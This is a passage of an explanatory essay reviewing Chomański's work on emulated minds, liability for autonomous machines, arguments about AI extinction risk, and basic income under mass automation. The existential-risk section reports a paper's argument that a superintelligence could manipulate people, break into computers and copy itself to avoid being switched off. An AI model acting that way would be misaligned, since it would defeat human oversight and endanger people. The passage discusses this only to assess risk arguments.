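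Real scientists and regulators are neither as good nor as bad as the people in the two cases. A licensing board for sim makers might serve special interests. Chomański cites studies that found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. He therefore suggests that sims could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. If one agency did its job badly, a sim could switch to another. Sims might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

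An emulated cat or dog can't hire an agency. Chomański compares creating one to letting a genie save stray kittens and puppies, which would otherwise die before they could feel anything, by placing them as pets. He thinks whether to create emulated animals also depends on how people will treat them. He has little faith in extending the American Animal Welfare Act, which excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He proposes instead that outsiders could sue on behalf of an abused sim and keep part of the damages. He notes that they would then profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers for sim makers might help limit the problem.

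Competition could also make protection worse. Customers can punish a bad agency only if they find out what it did and leave, and a sim might never learn that its agency had copied it. It also could not leave if the owner of its hardware refused to transfer it. Even with many agencies to choose from, the sim would still depend on one source of electricity. If owners could copy workers cheaply, wages might also fall until many sims could not afford a decent agency. Governments might want the makers' investment even more than the sims' taxes, and could attract it with weak rules.

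None of this shows that a single public authority would do better, since a sim could not escape a bad one. But Chomański holds existing institutions to a standard of evidence that his competing agencies, which he calls "merely schematic", have never had to meet. He is suitably cautious in his conclusion, leaving the choice of institutions open and saying only that he is more optimistic about the competitive ones. A law giving each sim ownership of its hardware, which he mentions as Anders Sandberg's proposal, would make changing agencies much easier, but someone would still have to enforce it.

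### Liability for what machines do

In 2021 Chomański proposed a way to assign liability when an autonomous machine injures someone, without first deciding whether the machine is conscious. He starts from the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, under which employers are liable for harm their employees cause at work. He argues that the more control people have over a machine, the more of its conduct they should be responsible for.

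Chomański argues that designers should treat the machine as if it had interests and do what is best for it, as doctors and families do when they decide for a patient who can't, such as a small child. What is best depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists in pleasure or in getting what one wants, a designer may build a machine that most wants to obey. If it also requires an open future, the machine must be able to revise its highest goals. Chomański lets the designer choose between these views, but the choice affects who is responsible for what the machine does. The designer, and then whoever buys or hires the machine, must answer for everything an obedient machine does. The employer of an open-future machine would answer only for what it does at work, and the machine might have to pay for other harm from its own assets.

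This gives companies a financial reason to build freer machines. It doesn't stop a well-insured company from building contented servants, which fits Chomański's view that making them is wrong but should not usually be a crime. The machine's interests affect its design but do little to protect it from a cruel owner afterward. Victims also risk going uncompensated, because a free machine might have no money. Chomański suggests they could sue the manufacturer for negligent training if the harm was serious.

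He would also replace most punishment of machines with compensation. A machine that can't suffer can't be punished in the usual sense, and it seems unjust to punish someone else for what it did. Chomański compares the machine to a criminal who enjoys prison, and says it would be better to make that criminal pay his victim. A critic might worry that a rich company would treat a few deaths as a business expense. Chomański would still allow the prosecution of people who tell a machine to commit a crime or to reach its goal by any means, but people who were merely careless would usually only owe compensation.

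In 2023, according to his abstract on PhilPeople, Chomański examined Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's proposal to allow autonomous weapons only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions nobody could predict or intend.

### Arguments against existential risk

Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess three arguments critics use to dismiss the danger of extinction. Chomański co-wrote the paper with six others, so we can't assume that any particular step is his.

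According to the first argument, talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation by attracting investment and giving technology executives too much influence over policy. The authors find this largely unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT better explains the investment, and they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in 2024. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. This shows that people had not forgotten present harms, but not how much attention those harms would have received without the talk of extinction. The authors allow that there may be some distraction.

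The second argument is that AI could destroy us only through human failings, such as carelessness and greed, and that since we should correct these anyway, we hardly need to study superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The authors agree that correcting such failings would reduce many risks, but they reply that separate research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If the critic counts poor coordination as a human failing too, then every technological disaster comes from human failings and the claim becomes trivial. We might also have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. This is the paper's most convincing reply, because it works even if superintelligence is unlikely.

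The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. We can decide not to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. The authors think the later chances are unpromising, because a superintelligence could manipulate people, break into computer systems and copy itself. Much of this follows from how they define superintelligence. Their opponents doubt that intelligence alone would get it the chips and electricity it needs, and the authors reply only that it would probably find a way.

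Swoboda and colleagues consider it more promising to stop before anyone builds such a system, but developers might not recognize the danger, and competitors might not agree to stop. Their example is a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. It came from the Future of Life Institute, where their co-author Risto Uuk works. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), but Swoboda and colleagues report that no leading laboratory joined the pause. Chomański also wrote about the letter in a separate paper, and his abstract on PhilPeople refers to the "alleged need" for a pause, so he may have had doubts. The letter had no legal force, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a binding pause would work.

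## Mass unemployment from automation, income and meaningful work

AI could do great harm by leaving most people with no way to earn a living. In *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution* (2019), Chomański accepts that automation will probably cause mass unemployment but denies that the state will have to redistribute wealth on a massive scale in response. He argues mainly against Mark Walker, who also devised the robot nanny thought experiment.

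In *BIG and Technological Unemployment* (2014), Walker argues that we will need at least a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone without conditions. The usual reply is that productivity has risen for two hundred years without automation causing lasting unemployment. Walker responds that people have contributed muscle and brains to production, and that machines now outcompete us at both in many jobs. In a later book, which the Citizen's Income Trust reviewed, he adds that capitalism found no new jobs for horses after the combustion engine. He proposes to pay every American citizen $10,000 a year, partly from a new value-added tax. Chomański thinks people might gain from cheaper goods, which horses could not do because they never bought anything.

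Chomański and Walker both expect mass unemployment, so figures on jobs can test that premise but can't settle their disagreement. The philosopher Lucas Scripter cites mixed evidence in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026). A 2025 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found signs of AI displacing people in entry-level jobs, while David Autor and other economists predicted in 2021 that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers for two decades. If companies hire fewer beginners, that suggests AI can replace some of them, but it doesn't show whether they find other work, let alone how they would live if there were none. Someone who loses a job today can look for another or live on a partner's wages, but few people would have either option in a fully automated economy.

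Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, doubts that automation must lead to mass unemployment. In the lecture *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018), he predicts that machines will be able to do almost all of today's work within 50 to 100 years. Yet he expects most people in 2100 to work for pay, because we will "find things to do", many of them ways of competing with each other. The new jobs may pay badly. In *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014), Turner noted that many of America's fastest-growing occupations were low-wage, such as nursing aide and food server.

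### Falling prices and the cost of land

Chomański argues that mass unemployment from automation is at least as likely to leave the unemployed with a decent standard of living, even without large-scale redistribution, as it is to cause mass suffering. One reason he gives is that automation will raise productivity and lower wages, which he expects to bring prices down.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a household earns and spends $40,000 a year. Automation cuts its income by 60 percent, to $16,000, and cuts all prices by 70 percent. Everything the household used to buy now costs $12,000, so it is better off. But if $12,000 of its original spending was rent, and rents do not fall, then everything else costs $8,400 and the household needs $20,400 to live as it did before, which is $4,400 more than it earns.

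Turner gives reasons to expect this problem in *Between Debt and the Devil* (2016), the book Chomański responds to. John Danaher sets out two of its arguments in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The first is that computers keep getting cheaper, so land makes up a growing share of wealth. If an investor has $50 in computers and $50 in land, and the computers lose half their value, land rises from half of the total to two-thirds. But this doesn't make land harder to afford, since its price hasn't changed.

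The second argument is more worrying for the unemployed. As people get richer, they soon have enough food and clothing, so they spend more on homes in the most attractive parts of the most attractive cities. The supply of such places can't grow much, so their prices rise. Banks then lend more for property because it looks like a safe investment, which raises prices further. According to figures Danaher reports, land accounts for about 80 percent of the rise in house prices in advanced economies since 1950.

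In reply, Chomański mentions a Chinese company that 3D-printed ten houses and cites an article on how zoning rules make housing expensive. He also suggests that people might live on floating settlements at sea or on Mars. He thinks it is unclear whether this is any more fanciful than a machine that can do every human job, a possibility everyone in the debate takes seriously. He concedes that most of his suggestions would do little about the shortage of attractive land, which may be Turner's main concern, but adds that faster and more comfortable transport could make distant places more attractive.

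The table shows how much these replies would help. It gives what the household's old way of life would cost per year, assuming that one-third of its rent pays for the building and two-thirds for the land.

| | Other goods | Building | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $28,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Other goods cost 70% less | $8,400 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $20,400 |
| The building also costs 70% less | $8,400 | $1,200 | $8,000 | $17,600 |
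| The land also costs 25% less | $8,400 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $15,600 |

With an income of $16,000, the household can afford its old way of life only in the last row. On these numbers, cheap buildings are not enough, so Chomański's argument also needs his point about transport. He could add that people without jobs have less reason to live near offices and could move to places where land is cheap, though they would have to leave their friends and perhaps a good hospital.

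He also considers whether people could keep earning by enhancing themselves, and reports anecdotal evidence that drugs such as Adderall already make healthy workers more productive. Hughes (2014), in *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*, doubts that drugs, education or brain machines would keep most people ahead of machines for long. That seems right if machines keep improving, since they would soon overtake a worker whom a pill had made somewhat faster.

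### Charity and the power of donors

A household with no income can't pay even $15,600. Falling prices reduce how much help it needs, but someone still has to provide that help, and Chomański looks to charity. He estimates from earlier research that the hours people volunteer are worth about three times as much as the money they donate.

The unemployed would have plenty of time to volunteer, but volunteering can't pay a neighbor's rent, and an hour of help is worth less once a machine can do the same thing cheaply. If half of all households had no income, and their costs were those in the third row of the table, each of the other households would have to give an average of $17,600 a year. The owners of the machines could perhaps afford that, but they might not want to. Chomański mentions that robot soldiers might protect the rich from a revolution, in which case the poor would have to rely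 more on the generosity of the rich.

Republicans object to this reliance itself, for the same reason that they object to a slave's dependence on a kind master. If a rich family pays a former taxi driver's rent, he will probably think twice before criticizing them in public, even if they have never asked for anything in return. In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, Pettit (2007) points out that people with a universal right to an income would not have to present themselves as a separate class who depend on others' goodwill.

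Chomański states the objection fairly, noting that it assumes only that little would stop donors from imposing arbitrary conditions, not that they often do so. He says he lacks the space for a full reply, but hopes at least to shift the burden of argument onto defenders of basic income.

Robert Taylor replies more fully in *Donation without Domination* (2018). He proposes that the state regulate and subsidize many competing private providers of support, much as Chomański later suggested competing protectors for emulated minds. If one charity treated the taxi driver badly, he could presumably go to another. A 2019 post on the philanthropy blog HistPhil about Taylor's article adds that welfare officials can have more arbitrary power than private donors, because the state dominates the market for charity and attaches conditions to its benefits.

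This is a good argument against conditional welfare, but a basic income has no conditions, so no official decides whether the taxi driver deserves it. Legislators could still cut the payment, but they would have to cut everyone's at once, which is harder than refusing one man. Taylor's plan is also awkward for Chomański to borrow, since the state would presumably pay the subsidies out of taxes. Without the subsidies, there might be too few charities for anyone to have a real choice.

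### Whether the state may tax the rich to help

Even if Chomański is right about the odds, it may be unwise to wait and see. In *Planning for Mass Unemployment*, the philosopher Aaron James argues that we should introduce a basic income before mass unemployment becomes likely, because the risk is credible, the outcome would be terrible and the precaution is relatively cheap. People buy fire extinguishers for the same reasons. If the pessimists' forecast is about as likely as Chomański's, as he seems willing to grant, the case for precaution is strong.

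But homeowners buy fire extinguishers with their own money, whereas a government would fund a basic income by taxing people who may not agree to it. Chomański claims that even if we have a duty to help the unemployed, it doesn't follow that anyone may take other people's property by force. He argues from cases, as Huemer does. Here is an example in the same style. Rosa is rich, and she knows that her neighbor has lost his job and is struggling to buy food, but she refuses to help him. She behaves badly, but many people would still say that another neighbor may not rob her at gunpoint and give the money to the unemployed man.

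How people judge this case may depend on how badly off the neighbor is. If he were about to starve, fewer people would object to someone taking bread from Rosa's kitchen. Chomański's moral claim is therefore most persuasive if his prediction is correct and the unemployed are not desperate.

As Chomański notes, Walker later defended basic income for its good consequences. That defense doesn't depend on a duty to help implying a right to use force. Chomański could reply that it is wrong to take property even for good results, but he would then need a stronger claim than his claim about duty. Otherwise, the two philosophers are back to disagreeing about how much suffering a basic income would prevent.

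The philosopher John K. Davis denies that such a program would take anyone's property. In *Automation Creates a New Kind of Collective Property*, he argues that the wages employers no longer have to pay after automation belong to everyone collectively, so the state can spend that money on basic incomes. The amount exactly equals the income that the workers lost.

Falling prices are a problem for this argument. Suppose a bakery replaces a baker who earned $40,000 a year with a machine that costs almost nothing to run. Rival bakeries do the same, and competition forces them all to cut prices, which reduces this bakery's revenue by $30,000 a year. The state can then collect only $10,000 of the baker's former pay, because customers have saved the rest. If Chomański is right about prices, the fund could be much smaller than Davis expects.

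Taxing land is easier to defend. Hughes mentions Thomas Paine's idea of giving citizens grants for their share of natural resources. Nobody made the land, and if Turner is right, its owners will get richer as technology improves without doing anything. Taxing that gain seems less like robbing Rosa, although many owners bought their land with money they had earned.

### Purpose without work

Chomański measures living standards mainly by the goods and services people can afford. In a note, he asks whether the newly jobless would also come to feel that their lives lack meaning. He replies that Walker has the same problem, because neither a basic income nor charity can replace the purpose people find in working and providing for a family. He doesn't pursue the question further and refers readers to Danaher. PhilPeople's list of his department's newest titles includes nothing by him on the subject.

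This is a fair reply to Walker, but a basic income and charity may still affect people's sense of purpose differently. Someone with a secure income can plan to spend five years studying or looking after a parent, while someone who lives on charity has to keep the donors happy. But charities also need volunteers, and volunteering may give people some of the purpose they used to find in a job.

Danaher (2017), in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, is fairly positive about losing jobs. He defines work as using a skill for economic reward. As Scripter quotes him, people can also achieve excellence, find a community and contribute to society through hobbies and volunteering, but mostly don't because their jobs take up their time. He worries most that machines will also take over activities outside the economy. If they do the science and run the charities too, people may have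 little left to do in place of their jobs.

Caleb Althorpe and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns share part of this worry in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*. They list five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaning and contributing to society. They think people could get the first four outside work if something like a basic income supported them. Contributing to society, however, requires work, because they count any activity that meets other people's needs as work, paid or not. On this definition, a machine can put a soup kitchen volunteer out of work as well as a paid cook. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect people to keep doing much of the care work and argue that everyone should share its burdens equally.

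According to *AI, automation and the lightening of work*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson would rather keep jobs, and they call basic income "defeatist" because it accepts a future with less work. They think we could avoid that future by developing AI in a different direction, and they cite evidence that people are more satisfied when they contribute to society.

Scripter objects to the idea that other activities can make up for lost work, because he thinks what gives a person's life meaning depends on that person's history. A translator who loses her job at 55 might take up pottery and enjoy it, but pottery has no connection to the writers she spent thirty years learning to translate, or to the colleagues who knew how good she was. Scripter is mainly concerned with the period when many people have lost their jobs but many others still have theirs.

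Chomański suggests that automation will take long enough for people to prepare somewhat. That may help a student who has not yet chosen a career, but the translator can't spend those thirty years again on something else. Scripter's argument is weaker for people born after most jobs have disappeared, since they would never have built their lives around a job.
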